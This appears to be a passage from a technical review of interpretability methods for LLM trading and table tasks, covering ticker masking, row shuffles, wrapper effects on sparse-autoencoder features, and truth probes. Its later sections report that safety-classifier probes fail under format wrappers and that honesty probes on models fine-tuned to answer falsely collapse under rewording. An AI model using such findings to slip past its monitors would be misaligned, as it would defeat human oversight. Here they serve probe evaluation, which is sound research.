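The software translates between aliases and real tickers whenever an agent looks something up, so a blinded agent never receives a real identifier. It also reshuffles the aliases between runs so that no alias becomes a lasting name for one ticker.

Each agent works in one of three modes. In *memory-only* mode it receives a list of identifiers and the state of its account, with no market data. In *fixed-candidate* mode it also receives a table of price indicators for a selection of stocks, and in *open-research* mode it has six tools for looking up data itself. Zhu and colleagues ran the full comparison on one model, Step-3.5-Flash, and report the median total return:

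| Mode | Real names and dates | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-only | −0.16% | 0.00% |
| Fixed-candidate | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Open-research | −2.11% | −1.83% |

With no market data, real names alone were enough to make the model trade, while it held cash when the prompt showed aliases. The trades lost only 0.16%, so memory brought no profit here. The instructions allowed the model to act if it had a view on an identifier and to return an empty order list if it had no basis for a decision.

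Zhu and colleagues describe the result inconsistently. In their introduction, they say the model declined to trade in all 25 cases even though it received the same numbers as before, but in their discussion they say it had no market data. The account in the discussion fits the table better, because the same model did trade with names hidden in the two modes that supplied data. In those modes, hiding the names hardly changed its returns.

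Three other models in open-research mode did slightly worse with names and dates hidden. The median return fell from −0.15% to −1.43% for GPT-5.5, from −2.97% to −4.07% for Doubao-Seed-2.0 and from −0.40% to −1.44% for Claude Opus 4.7. None of the three became more cautious. The share of steps in which Claude placed no orders fell from 20% with real names to 2% with aliases, and its turnover more than tripled. So masking can make one model stop trading and another trade more, depending on the rest of the prompt.

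The masks hide names well but not perfectly. Ten models guessed the stock and date behind 200 masked prompts, and the best had the right ticker among its five guesses 10.2% of the time. Five random guesses among 300 stocks would succeed about 1.7% of the time.

The agent's written reasons also don't reliably show whether it is recalling facts about a company. In stock-blind runs, it wrote that a stock's "valuation is now elevated" and that its "fundamental support remains strong", although it had no data on valuation or fundamentals and no company name from which to recall them. A feature labelled "high valuation" might be active in such a run because the model is producing phrases analysts commonly use.

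Another trading system, BlindTrade, masks company names throughout. In *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, Jeon and Lee (2026) replaced every S&P 500 ticker with a code, so AAPL became STOCK_0026. They also replaced words in news headlines such as "Apple", "iPhone" and "Tim Cook", which identify the company as surely as its ticker does. They kept each stock's sector. Four agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the masked stocks for momentum, news, likely reversals and risk. A network then combined the scores with the agents' written reasoning, and a trading policy chose the portfolio.

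From January to August 2025, BlindTrade had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility, scaled to a year) of 1.40 ± 0.22 over 20 random seeds. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 scored 0.64. Without the language model's features, BlindTrade scored 1.14, so most of its performance did not depend on them. In a separate run over 2024 and 2025, with different settings and a shorter training period, BlindTrade scored 0.69 and the index fund scored 1.06.

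Jeon and Lee wanted to show that the agents' signals do not depend on remembered tickers, so they shuffled the second network's scores among the stocks. The small correlation between scores and returns fell from 0.015 to 0.0004. This shows that it matters which stock receives which score, but it doesn't test the effect of names, because every score came from a masked prompt. They acknowledge that they never ran the system with real tickers, so the effect of masking is unknown.

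Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, did test models both with and without names. They gave five open models equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable items about each of 427 American companies and asked them to buy or sell. Their bias score is

π = (buy decisions − sell decisions) ÷ (buy decisions + sell decisions)

which is 1 if a model always buys, −1 if it always sells and 0 if it does each equally often.

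| Model | π with real names | π with names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.575 | +0.401 |
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.623 | +0.003 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | +0.095 | +0.026 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.000 | +0.291 |
| Mistral-24B | −0.029 | +0.650 |

Without the names, Llama lost its strong tendency to buy, while Qwen kept most of its own. Gemma and Mistral were neutral with real names but leaned towards buying without them, so a masked prompt cannot serve as a neutral baseline. These differences may not come from the names alone, because Park and colleagues also added a sentence to the masked prompt saying that the identifier was missing and asking the model to judge by the evidence. The mask covered only the ticker and name fields. In a reply about Boeing, Qwen mentions the 737 MAX, which suggests that the evidence sometimes revealed the company's identity.

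### From decisions to features

All these results concern behaviour and don't show which features respond to names. But since a name can change what a model does even when the prompt contains no figures, a feature that researchers found on prompts with real names may partly reflect the names.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for strong recent momentum on 1,000 prompts, and half of the positive examples concern the same ten technology companies. The probe can do well by recognising the companies. Testing it on new prompts about the same companies would not reveal this, so the test set needs companies that are not in the training set. TradeArena has only three assets, which is hardly enough to hold any out. "Sparse-autoencoder features under paraphrase" covers SAE probes tested on altered names.

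The memory-only mode also suggests a check that needs no swap, which is to measure the feature on prompts that list real tickers but give no figures. A feature labelled "strong recent momentum" should stay near its inactive level for every company. If it is active for Nvidia and inactive for Pfizer, the name alone accounts for the difference. This check would also catch a feature that combines name and figures, at least if the name has an effect of its own.

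### Features tested across companies

The closest feature-level counterpart to these trading tests is *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model* (Mohl, Bismuth and colleagues, 2026). It studies a small network (8.2 million parameters) that reads no English and predicts the next message in a stock's order flow. The messages are new orders, cancellations and executions, each written as 26 tokens. Together they determine the limit order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell at each price, but the network never receives the book. Mohl and colleagues trained the network on eight large American stocks from 2022 to 2025.

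The probes tested whether the network tracks order-flow imbalance, a measure of net buying pressure that helps explain short-term price moves. It is calculated from how each message changes the queues at the best buying and selling prices. If 200 shares join the queue of buyers and 50 leave the queue of sellers, with prices unchanged, the imbalance rises by 200 − (−50) = 250. When the best price moves, the calculation counts a whole queue as gained or lost. The probes had to recover the sum over 500 messages from the network's recurrent state, a running memory updated at every token.

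The score is R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a probe explains. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Mohl and colleagues used two baselines. One was a copy of the network with random weights, which shows how much a probe can recover from any network of that design, trained or not. The other was a snapshot of the order book, which shows how much of the quantity one could guess from the state of the market at a single moment. These are the results for Google shares in January 2026, after the training period:

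| Quantity | Trained network | Random weights | Book snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-flow imbalance | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Traded volume | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Price volatility | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Half the bid–ask spread | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Depth of the book | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

The spread has the highest score, but the random network already reaches 0.43, so about half of that score requires no learning. Order-flow imbalance scores lower and is better evidence, because neither baseline comes close. For depth, a book snapshot from 500 messages earlier beats the trained network. (A current snapshot would contain the answer.)

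Mohl and colleagues then repeated the test on all eight training stocks and on two that the network had never processed, JPMorgan Chase and Oracle. R² for order-flow imbalance was between 0.26 and 0.60 on eight of the ten, including both new ones. It was near zero on Meta and Microsoft, which were in the training set. On every stock, R² was at most 0.04 for the random network and at most 0.14 for the book snapshot.

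Mohl and colleagues trace the two failures to rare bursts of extreme imbalance, which account for most of the variance in some stocks and which the probes miss. When they replaced each value with its rank, R² was at least 0.4 on every stock. Unfamiliarity cannot explain the failures, but the two new stocks scored about 0.15 below the trend among the training stocks, so familiarity may help a little.

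This rules out the idea that the network tracks buying pressure only for familiar companies. But it isn't quite a ticker swap, because moving from Google to Oracle changes the whole message stream, and Mohl and colleagues mention no ticker symbol in the input, so there may have been no name to swap. They report how well imbalance can be decoded for each stock, but not whether a probe fitted on Google works unchanged on Oracle. If the direction differed from stock to stock, every score could be high without any single feature tracking imbalance across companies. Fitting the probe on eight stocks and applying it to the other two would settle this with the data they already have.

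Some evidence suggests that the network uses this information. When Mohl and colleagues pushed its state from typical selling pressure towards typical buying pressure, the predicted probability that the next message would be a buy rose from 0.42 to 0.61. Pushes of equal size along 30 directions built from shuffled labels did not have this effect. Mohl and colleagues do not report trying this on the two new stocks.

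Park and colleagues did test an intervention across companies. Their study is the source of the claim that a single neuron can shift a language model's investment recommendations. They worked as follows:

1. Rank the neurons by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "buy" over "sell".
2. Split the 427 companies into two groups, A and B.
3. For each leading candidate, add a constant Δ to its activation at every token and use group A to find the Δ that produces each target value of π.
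4. Apply the same values of Δ to group B and keep the neuron that comes closest to the targets.

For Qwen3-8B, the chosen neuron in layer 23 had a root-mean-square error of 0.038 against its targets on group B. Adding −11.44 to its activation moved π from +0.575 to −0.010 and changed 29.6% of the decisions. In all five models, π rose or fell steadily with Δ, and the curves for individual companies followed the same pattern. Group B was not fully held out, because the initial ranking used all 427 companies and the final choice depended on B. In a later experiment with long documents, however, the neuron also kept Qwen bearish on 100 companies not used in the calibration.

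So the neuron's effect carries over from one real company to another, but that does not show what the neuron tracks. Park and colleagues added the same constant whichever company the prompt named, and a neuron that simply makes the word "buy" more likely would pass their test. They do not report the neuron's activation for different companies without the added constant, and they did not test prompts with hidden names. They claim only that the neuron adjusts a general tendency to buy or sell. To learn whether it also carries information about companies, one could keep the evidence fixed, replace XOM with CVX and then ZQXV, and measure the neuron's activation without adding anything.

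### When a swap breaks the reading

If a feature changes after a swap, it may have depended on the name. Alternatively, the unfamiliar symbol may have disturbed the way the model processes the prompt, so that the information is still there but in a form the feature no longer responds to.

*Vernier* (Yu, 2026) tested this with questions about cause and effect. In one, husbands set alarms with certain probabilities. Yu replaced "husband" with X₂ and "alarm" with X₃ but kept the numbers, the question and the correct answer the same. Such replacements reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on CRASS, a set of counterfactual questions, from 84.5% to 50.5%. Yu then asked whether the model had lost the information it needed or was failing to read it out.

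Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost never lead to the same state, so information about the prompt is hardly ever strictly lost. It is still unclear how easily the rest of the network can access that information. Yu trained a small set of additional weights on CLadder, a set of causal questions, using both the original and the placeholder version of each question. Qwen's accuracy on new CLadder placeholder questions rose from 54.5% to 89.3%, and its accuracy on the originals also rose. On CRASS, which was not used in training, the gap between the two versions shrank only from 34.0 to 24.8 percentage points.

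In the first of two further tests that looked inside the model, Yu trained a probe to identify the original variable names from the model's state on original prompts, then applied it to the placeholder versions. With twelve possible answers, the probe was right 48.0% of the time before the model's additional training and 69.5% after it. Yu concludes that the training made the content easier to recover instead of erasing it. However, the placeholder prompt still describes X₃ as "ringing" or "silent", words that suggest an alarm, which partly explains the probe's success. The probe also recovers the story's vocabulary, not the answer to the question.

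The second test was activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Yu took the state at the last token of the original prompt, about 80% of the way through the network, and inserted it at the same place in the placeholder run. The untrained Qwen then gave the same answer as on the original prompt in 97% of cases, compared with 68.5% when the state came from an unrelated question. This shows that the state at that point largely determines the answer. The result is weaker evidence that the information was still present in the placeholder run, because the inserted state was computed from the real names.

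Yu's argument that the readout is faulty is therefore plausible but not conclusive, and it does not apply to every model. Phi-3-mini's gap on the training task closed mainly because the model got worse on the original questions, and Qwen2.5-1.5B failed the internal tests.

If placeholders shifted every state by the same amount, a researcher could subtract the shift and keep using the old probe. Yu tried subtracting the average difference between the two versions, and also tried more flexible corrections fitted on 500 questions. None closed the gap on the causal questions. On a logical deduction task, a nonlinear correction reduced the gap from 9 points to 1, so whether such a correction works depends on the task.

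For the "large unrealised loss" feature, repeating the content change under the mask helps to separate the possibilities. Suppose the feature's value is 6.0 for the loss and 0.5 for the gain with real tickers, and 7.5 and 2.0 with masks. The mask has raised both values by 1.5, but the content effect (loss minus gain) is still 5.5. The feature still distinguishes losses from gains, and only a threshold fitted on real names would need to change.

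If the feature reads 3.1 and 2.9 instead, the content effect has almost disappeared. The researcher can then train a new probe on some of the masked prompts and test it on others. If the new probe succeeds, the loss is still easy to decode but the old feature doesn't detect it, so the old label holds only for prompts with real names. If the new probe fails, the model may not represent the loss in an easily decodable form without a familiar company, or the probe may have had too few examples. A success also needs checking, because the new probe may have detected only the minus sign.

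## Reordering rows and rearranging the prompt

Row reordering moves each record's tokens without changing them, whereas a ticker swap changes a few tokens and leaves the others in place. The order of a table sometimes carries information, so reordering is not necessarily the safest of the four surface changes, even though it neither adds nor removes a fact about any holding. After the rows move, a researcher also has to decide which token in the new prompt corresponds to the one she read before.

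### When a row shuffle preserves content

The most explicit rules for a valid shuffle come from a benchmark of data analysis. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*, test whether language models still get the right answer from a spreadsheet or CSV file after an edit that should leave the answer unchanged. For row shuffles they require the following:

- Only whole records move. Headers, footnotes, blank separators and separate blocks of totals stay where they are.
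- The shuffled table contains exactly the same records as the original, duplicates included, and every value keeps its type. If the text "1" turns into the number 1, the shuffle is invalid.
- The table has at least five records, and at least 80% of them change position.
- The question does not depend on the order. Questions about the first row or neighbouring records are out, and so are questions about a sequence that no column records.
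- No formula or merged cell ties one row to another in a way that the shuffle would break.

A brokerage statement with a running-balance column shows why the last rule matters. Each balance is the previous balance plus the current transaction, so after a shuffle the column no longer adds up, and a feature that changes may be responding to a real contradiction. Sorted tables are less of a problem because, if holdings run from the largest loss to the smallest, anyone can rebuild the ranking from the losses.

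The 80% rule excludes shuffles that leave too many records in place. In a table of five records, at least four have to move, and 89 of the 120 possible orders satisfy that. But because the rule only counts changes of position, it allows shuffles that keep most neighbours together. Moving the top record to the bottom, for example, changes every record's position, yet almost every record still follows the same neighbour as before. A researcher testing for dependence on neighbours should also count how many adjacent pairs the shuffle preserves.

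Shi and colleagues supplement the rules with three checks. A program compares the two files, a language model recomputes the answer from both without access to the edit plan, and human experts vote on each case. About 86% of the candidates across all the benchmark's edits passed the vote.

Other studies of shuffled tables use looser filters. In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for questions with words such as "first", "last" and "top", checked them by hand and removed those that depended on order. They removed 3.0% of the questions in one set based on Wikipedia tables and none in TAT-QA, a set based on financial reports. A keyword search can miss rows that get their meaning from the row above, such as "of which, deferred" in a company's accounts, so some of the TAT-QA shuffles may have changed the content.

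Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models*, built a test called StructQA in which three of the five question types refer to a row by its number. If a question asks for the value in row 2, shuffling the rows changes the correct answer, so a model that gives the same answer before and after is wrong at least once. They report that Llama2-7B, GPT-3.5 and a model specialised in tables all had an answer robustness below 40%. For questions with row numbers, that figure is evidence about the effect of layout only if the answer key changes with each shuffle.

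### Where to read the feature in a shuffled table

In a decoder-only transformer, the activations on a row depend on all the rows above it. If PFE moves above XOM in the invented portfolio, the XOM row keeps the same tokens, but they now come after the PFE row and at later positions. The text up to the end of the XOM row is itself a prompt, so the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues applies to it. When the rows above XOM change, the state at the end of its row almost certainly changes too.

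The rows below XOM don't affect the state at the end of its row. The two orders that begin with XOM therefore give the same state, so the six possible orders produce only five different states at that position.

We can compare a feature across the orders by reading it after the whole table, at the shared final colon of "Decision:", or by matching records, which means reading it at the end of the XOM row wherever that row now is. Here are two imaginary features that both track content perfectly. The row-loss feature is 6 at the end of a row with a large loss and 0 everywhere else. The running-total feature is the sum, in dollars, of all gains and losses up to that point.

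| Order of rows | Row-loss, end of first row | Row-loss, end of XOM row | Running total, end of XOM row | Running total, final colon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOM, PFE, KO | 6 | 6 | −8,400 | −8,210 |
| XOM, KO, PFE | 6 | 6 | −8,400 | −8,210 |
| PFE, XOM, KO | 0 | 6 | −8,090 | −8,210 |
| KO, XOM, PFE | 0 | 6 | −8,520 | −8,210 |
| PFE, KO, XOM | 0 | 6 | −8,210 | −8,210 |
| KO, PFE, XOM | 0 | 6 | −8,210 | −8,210 |

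Reading the row-loss feature at a fixed position, such as the end of the first row, makes it look much more sensitive to surface form than it is. The reading drops from 6 to 0 because a different company is in the first row after the reordering. Comparing readings for the same record before and after the reordering removes this error.

For the running total, matching by record creates an error instead. The feature correctly adds up whatever has come before, so its value at the XOM row depends on where that row is placed. Only its value after the table is the same in all six orders.

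The right remedy therefore depends on the label. If the label describes one holding ("this position has a large loss"), the researcher should match by record. If it describes the whole portfolio ("the portfolio is losing money"), she should read the feature after the table. Reading at the end is simpler, but it can miss a feature. For example, the row-loss feature is 0 at the final colon in all six orders and would still be 0 if the loss became a gain, so its constant value there is not evidence that it tracks the loss.

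Matching by record does not separate the effect of the record's position from the effect of which records are above it. The six orders can partly separate them. XOM is second in both PFE, XOM, KO and KO, XOM, PFE, so a difference between those two readings comes from which company precedes it, provided that the PFE and KO rows have the same number of tokens. In the two orders that put XOM third, the same two records are above it in a different sequence. If the reading is stable within each of these pairs but changes as XOM moves from first to third, the feature depends mainly on the record's position in the table.

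### What shuffling does to models' answers

Most of the evidence on shuffled tables concerns models' answers, not their features. In TrustDABench, Shi and colleagues scored eight models only on questions they had answered correctly before an edit, and counted how often the edit caused a wrong answer. Averaged over all twelve answer-preserving edits, the rate ranged from 9.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 37.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The most damaging edit for every model was appending rows marked as something other than real observations, such as totals or samples, which the models included in their calculations. Shuffling rows, shuffling columns and renaming headers had comparatively little effect.

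The models in that benchmark could write and run code, which probably explains part of the result. A line of Python that sums a column returns the same number whatever the order of the rows, even if the model's activations vary a lot. The weak effect is good for users of such systems, but it provides little evidence about the models' features.

In *The Mighty ToRR*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) gave models tables directly in the prompt, with no tools. They wrote each table in seven formats, including JSON, HTML, markdown and CSV. They also applied four structural changes, such as shuffling the rows and turning rows into columns. Counting the original structure, this produced 7 × 5 = 35 versions of each prompt. They ran 14 models, mostly from 2024, on about 100 examples from each of ten datasets.

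On average, nothing much happened. No format was consistently better than the others, and the structural changes neither raised nor lowered scores in a consistent way. On individual examples, however, the versions differed a lot. The robustness score in ToRR is

R = 1 − mean over examples of (best score − worst score across the 35 versions)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust model. It scored 0.70, so the gap between its best and worst versions of the same example averaged 0.30. Mixtral 8x7B was the least robust, with a score of 0.49. In an average over examples, changes that help on one example cancel changes that hurt on another, just as signed changes in a feature would cancel without the absolute value.

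The best-to-worst gap also has a weakness, which is that it grows with the number of versions. If a model answers every example correctly 99% of the time, with random errors unrelated to the format, the chance that all 35 versions are right is 0.99³⁵, or about 0.70, so the model's expected R is also about 0.70. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, which removes one source of chance, but any small edit can still change the answer when two tokens are almost equally likely. To interpret the gap fairly, one needs to compare it with the gap across 35 trivially different versions, such as ones that vary only in trailing spaces.

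They suggest that the models lack a representation of tables that is stable across formats, but their data can't establish this. A feature for each cell's value might be stable while a later step, such as comparing two numbers or writing out the answer, depends on the layout.

### Searching for the worst order

A random sample of orders can miss a rare order that makes the model or the feature fail. Suppose a feature's value is 6 in the portfolio's original order and in four of the other five orders, but 0 in the last. Its average surface effect over the five reorderings is 1.2, while the worst is 6. With three rows, a researcher can run all six orders, but a table of ten rows has 3,628,800. If one order in a hundred makes the feature fail, a random sample of 20 will miss all such orders about 82% of the time, and a researcher would need to sample roughly 300 to have a 95% chance of finding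 one.

Dong and colleagues search for bad orders instead of sampling them. Their method needs access to the model's weights and works as follows:

1. Represent the row order by a grid of weights. In a true reordering, each new row takes all its weight from one old row.
2. Relax this so that a new row can be a blend, such as 70% XOM and 30% KO, with the weights in every row and column of the grid adding up to 1. The order can now change in small steps.
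3. Feed the blended table to the model and compute the loss on the correct answer, which is high when the model finds that answer improbable.
4. Adjust the weights in the direction that raises the loss, with a penalty on blends that pushes them back towards a true reordering.
5. After 20 such steps, take the true reordering closest to the weights and test the model on it.

The columns have a grid of their own, and the header row stays on top. One table takes about ten seconds on a single A100 graphics processor. Models whose weights are closed, such as GPT-4o, can't go through this procedure, so Dong and colleagues tested them on random and reversed orders and on an evolutionary search, which keeps the worst orders found so far and recombines them. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it agreed with the reference. These are the scores on the Wikipedia questions:

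| Order of the table | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Rows reversed | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| Columns reversed | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Rows and columns in one random order | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Worst of 20 random orders | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Evolutionary search | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Gradient search, rows only | 0.38 | – |
| Gradient search, rows and columns | 0.26 | – |

For GPT-4o, a single random order gives 0.78, and the worst of 20 gives 0.65. An average over random orders would hide that difference. For Qwen the gap is only 0.03, so most of its drop seems to come from changing the original order at all. This may be because authors arrange tables sensibly, and because these Wikipedia tables may have been in the training data. Comparing two random orders would avoid that problem, since neither would be familiar.

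Reordering rows alone matters less than the larger drops suggest. Even an optimised row order lowered Qwen's score only from 0.47 to 0.38. Dong and colleagues point out that reordering the columns changes the token sequence inside every row, while reordering the rows does not.

The results for GPT-4o are hard to reconcile with ToRR, which includes questions from the same Wikipedia set. In ToRR, GPT-4o averaged 0.91 over all 35 versions, 28 of which had a structural change. If each of those 28 had cut the score to 0.78, the average could not have exceeded about 0.82. The two studies scored answers differently, and ToRR's prompts contained a worked example. It may also matter that Dong and colleagues scrambled rows and columns together. Their score for reversed rows alone was 0.91, the same as the ToRR average.

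Whether the average or the worst order matters more depends on how the prompt will be used. Software rarely shuffles a portfolio at random. It sorts by ticker or size and sends the same order every day, so a bad order could recur every day. An average over random orders would not describe such a system, so the test should include the order the system uses.

Dong and colleagues also made one internal measurement, comparing attention weights on a single example. Attention weights measure how much the model draws on each earlier token when it computes the current one. The example's table lists nine sports competitions, and the question asks which had the largest average attendance. With the rows in their original order, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly named Australia's State of Origin series. With the order found by the search, it copied out a garbled version of the table and gave no proper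 answer. From the original order to the new one, the weight on the cell naming the correct competition fell from 0.0149 to 0.0032, and the weight on the cell with its attendance figure fell from 0.0082 to 0.0025.

The matching correctly followed each cell to its new place. But the weights come from the tokens of the answer, and the two answers are very different texts. A model copying out the whole table will attend to all of it. Comparing the weights at the last token of the prompt, before either answer begins, would avoid this. A researcher could also search for the row order that moves a feature furthest from its original reading, instead of one that raises the loss on the correct answer.

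### Sparse features under wrappers, added context and punctuation

In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) applied six kinds of transformation to 1,000 English prompts and recorded the feature responses of 27 SAEs on eight language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. Some transformations surround the request with new material, such as an irrelevant sentence or a format wrapper. Two are local edits, one to punctuation and one to individual words. Mei and Ma always measured responses at the same words of the original request, even when new material had shifted those words to a different position. This is the prompt-level equivalent of matching by record.

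Each kind of transformation had five variants, and each variant had three versions whose changes Mei and Ma averaged. They then chose a group of features for each prompt and transformation:

1. Compute how far each feature moves, as the mean of |f(t(x)) − f(x)| over the variants. This is the surface effect, averaged over variants of one prompt instead of over prompts. Keep the features that move most.
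2. Of these, keep the ones that respond to most of the variants and nearly always in the same direction. With five variants and both cut-offs at 0.8, at least four of the five changes must share a direction.
3. If too many remain, take those with the largest surface effects.

Suppose one feature changes by +2, +2, +2, +2 and −1 across the five variants, and another by +3, −3, +3, −3 and +3. The second has the larger surface effect (3.0 versus 1.8), but only the first belongs to the group. This distinction helps when repairing a label, because a feature that rises by about 2 in every JSON wrapper may still separate losses from gains once the researcher shifts the threshold, as with the masked tickers. A single shift can't correct a feature that rises in one wrapper and falls in the next.

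The selected features responded far more to changes in the surroundings than to local edits. This held for all 27 SAEs, and for all 1,000 prompts after averaging over the SAEs. Mei and Ma scaled the responses to the six transformations so that they averaged 1, and found a difference of 0.874 between the two kinds. Since four transformations changed the surroundings and two were local edits, the average response to a change in the surroundings was roughly three times the response to a local edit.

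Size may explain some of this, since a wrapper or an added sentence usually brings in more new tokens than a few changed commas. Within each kind of transformation, stronger versions also tended to produce larger responses, with correlations of 0.95 for punctuation, 0.74 for irrelevant context and 0.50 for wrappers. So the comparison doesn't establish that a wrapper disturbs features more than a punctuation change of equal size.

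Mei and Ma fixed the chosen features and the expected direction of each, then tested them on variants they had not used in the selection. The features moved in the expected direction 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for features drawn at random from the same pool of features with large changes. Responses to a wrapper are therefore fairly systematic, so a researcher can estimate them on a few wrappers and expect them to recur on others of the same type.

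To see whether such changes matter, Mei and Ma trained probes on SAE activations to classify 1,800 prompts from a safety dataset, using Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Because the probes are linear, the change in a probe's score splits exactly into one term per feature:

change in score = sum over features of (weight × change in activation)

A feature with a weight of 1.0 whose value changes by 0.05 changes the score by 0.05, while one with a weight of 0.1 whose value changes by 5 changes it by 0.5. Inspecting only the largest weights would miss the second feature. In the experiment, groups of at most 20 selected features accounted for 43% of the total movement (the sum of the features' absolute contributions) in the Gemma probe and 56% in the Llama probe.

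The selected features also helped predict which prompts the probe would repeatedly misclassify after the transformation. The probe's margin on the original prompt (the distance between its score and the threshold) predicted these failures with an AUC of 0.863 for Gemma and 0.901 for Llama. Adding the selected features' contributions raised the AUC to 0.935 for Gemma and 0.958 for Llama. A safety probe can therefore fail under a new wrapper because a fairly small group of features reacts to the wrapper.

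These failures occurred in the probes, and Mei and Ma did not test whether the language models themselves responded differently. Their method also doesn't test whether any feature's label is accurate. It selects features that respond to surface changes and never changes the content, so a selected feature may still respond ten times as strongly to content. A feature that never enters a group may be robust, or it may be inactive on every version of the prompt. "Sparse-autoencoder features under paraphrase" covers how SAE features respond to rewording.

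### Blaming one feature for a failure

The feature that differs most between prompts a model fails and prompts it gets right may not be the cause of the failures. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) identified such a feature in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, proposed it as the cause, and then tested this explanation. They generated 300 prompts of the form "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The prompts varied in names, places, four sentence templates and eight objects.

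The model got 239 prompts right and 61 wrong. The sentence template, the nearest thing to a layout change, made no significant difference, but the object did. The model failed on 42 of 45 prompts (93.3%) when the object was "the keys" and on 19 of 255 (7.5%) with the other seven objects. Changing the object should not affect who receives it, so this is a surface effect on behaviour, more like swapping a ticker than changing the layout.

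Moghadasi and Ghaderi then compared all 24,576 features of an SAE at layer 8 between failed and successful prompts, using Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. Feature 17,491 ranked first, with d = 2.93, and its published label was about cryptographic keys. This suggested that the word "keys" activates a cryptography feature, which interferes with the choice of name.

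The explanation did badly in three tests. Removing the feature's contribution at every token of the 45 prompts did not help the model, which went from three correct answers to two. A classifier trained on the raw activations predicted failure as well as one trained on the top 100 SAE features (AUC 0.929 and 0.927), so the SAE had isolated nothing that wasn't already available in the activations. When the prompts were regenerated with five random seeds, using the same model and SAE, the failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one run.

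The ranking is unstable because the leading features were nearly tied in the original run. Feature 17,491 was active on 42 failed prompts and three successful ones, which matches the 45 prompts with "the keys". A feature that was 1 on those prompts and 0 on all others would have d = 2.91. The top three features scored 2.93, 2.90 and 2.89, and the tenth scored 2.66. They probably all detect the same word, so a few different prompts are enough to change which comes first. Feature 17,491 may well respond to "keys" just as strongly in the other four runs, but coming first in a near-tie is poor evidence that it has a special role.

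The near-tie also weakens the removal test. If ten or more features carry the same information, deleting one may change nothing even when the information matters. Removing the whole group would be a better test. But the feature was active on the three "keys" prompts that succeeded and inactive on most of the 19 failures with other objects, so it detects the word and doesn't explain why a particular prompt fails.

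The model may have failed by completing a common phrase rather than by choosing the wrong person. In English, "the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car", and Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any first word other than the right name as a failure. A tally of the words the model produced would show whether this happened.

The reading position probably helped the feature reach the top of the list. Moghadasi and Ghaderi averaged each feature over the last three tokens of the prompt, so in a prompt that ends "gave the keys to", the average includes the object itself. Reading only at "to" would show whether the information is still there when the model chooses its next word. Two more edits would test the feature's label, one changing "the keys" to "the car keys" and the other changing it to "the passwords". A feature for cryptography should be active on "the passwords" and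 inactive on "the car keys", and a feature for the word "keys" should do the reverse.

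## Truth and honesty probes under rewording

A truth probe is trained to separate true statements from false ones, and researchers often call the direction it finds a truth direction. Testing a truth probe is harder than testing a feature for the word "keys", where a researcher only has to change one word. No particular word makes a statement true, and the same fact can be worded in many ways. A probe that tracks truth should score "The capital of Australia is Canberra" high and the same sentence with "Sydney" low. It should also score "Australia's seat of government is in Canberra" high, although most of the words have changed.

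Some researchers label the answers for these probes as correct or incorrect. Others compare a model told or trained to answer honestly with one told or trained to answer falsely. The scores below are AUCs, meaning the chance that a random true (or honest) example scores higher than a random false one. They are based on internal activations, except for one based on a model's own yes/no judgements and one from a lexical baseline.

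### Models fine-tuned on wrong answers

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. One copy learned correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and the other learned plausible wrong answers. The fine-tuning trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to each model. A linear probe distinguished the "honest" copy's activations from the "dishonest" copy's with an AUC of 1.000 for four of the models and 0.9997 for the fifth, Pythia-1.4B. The same procedure gave an AUC of 0.72 to 0.84 on untuned models, where only the text of the answers could differ.

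Zolfaghari next took 106 held-out questions and reworded them in three ways: substituting words, restructuring the sentence, and translating it into another language and back. The probe still used the direction derived from the original wording. The last column below gives the probe's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects such as physics, philosophy and world history.

| Model | Word substitution | Restructuring | Back-translation | MMLU |
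|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.587 | 0.593 | 0.579 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.552 | 0.554 | 0.548 | 0.993 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.529 | 0.530 | 0.524 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-2B (mean of three runs) | 0.560 | 0.561 | 0.559 | 0.996 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.553 | 0.562 | 0.544 | 0.913 |

If each test had 106 examples of each kind, the standard error near chance is about 0.04, so the lowest of these scores are no better than guessing. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends substantially on the phrasing of the training questions.

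The MMLU results make it hard to believe that the probes depend on phrasing. MMLU questions share neither wording nor content with TruthfulQA, so such a probe should do at least as badly on them as on a paraphrase. The results also count against memorisation, because a probe that detected questions the models had memorised in fine-tuning would fail on MMLU, which was not part of the fine-tuning data.

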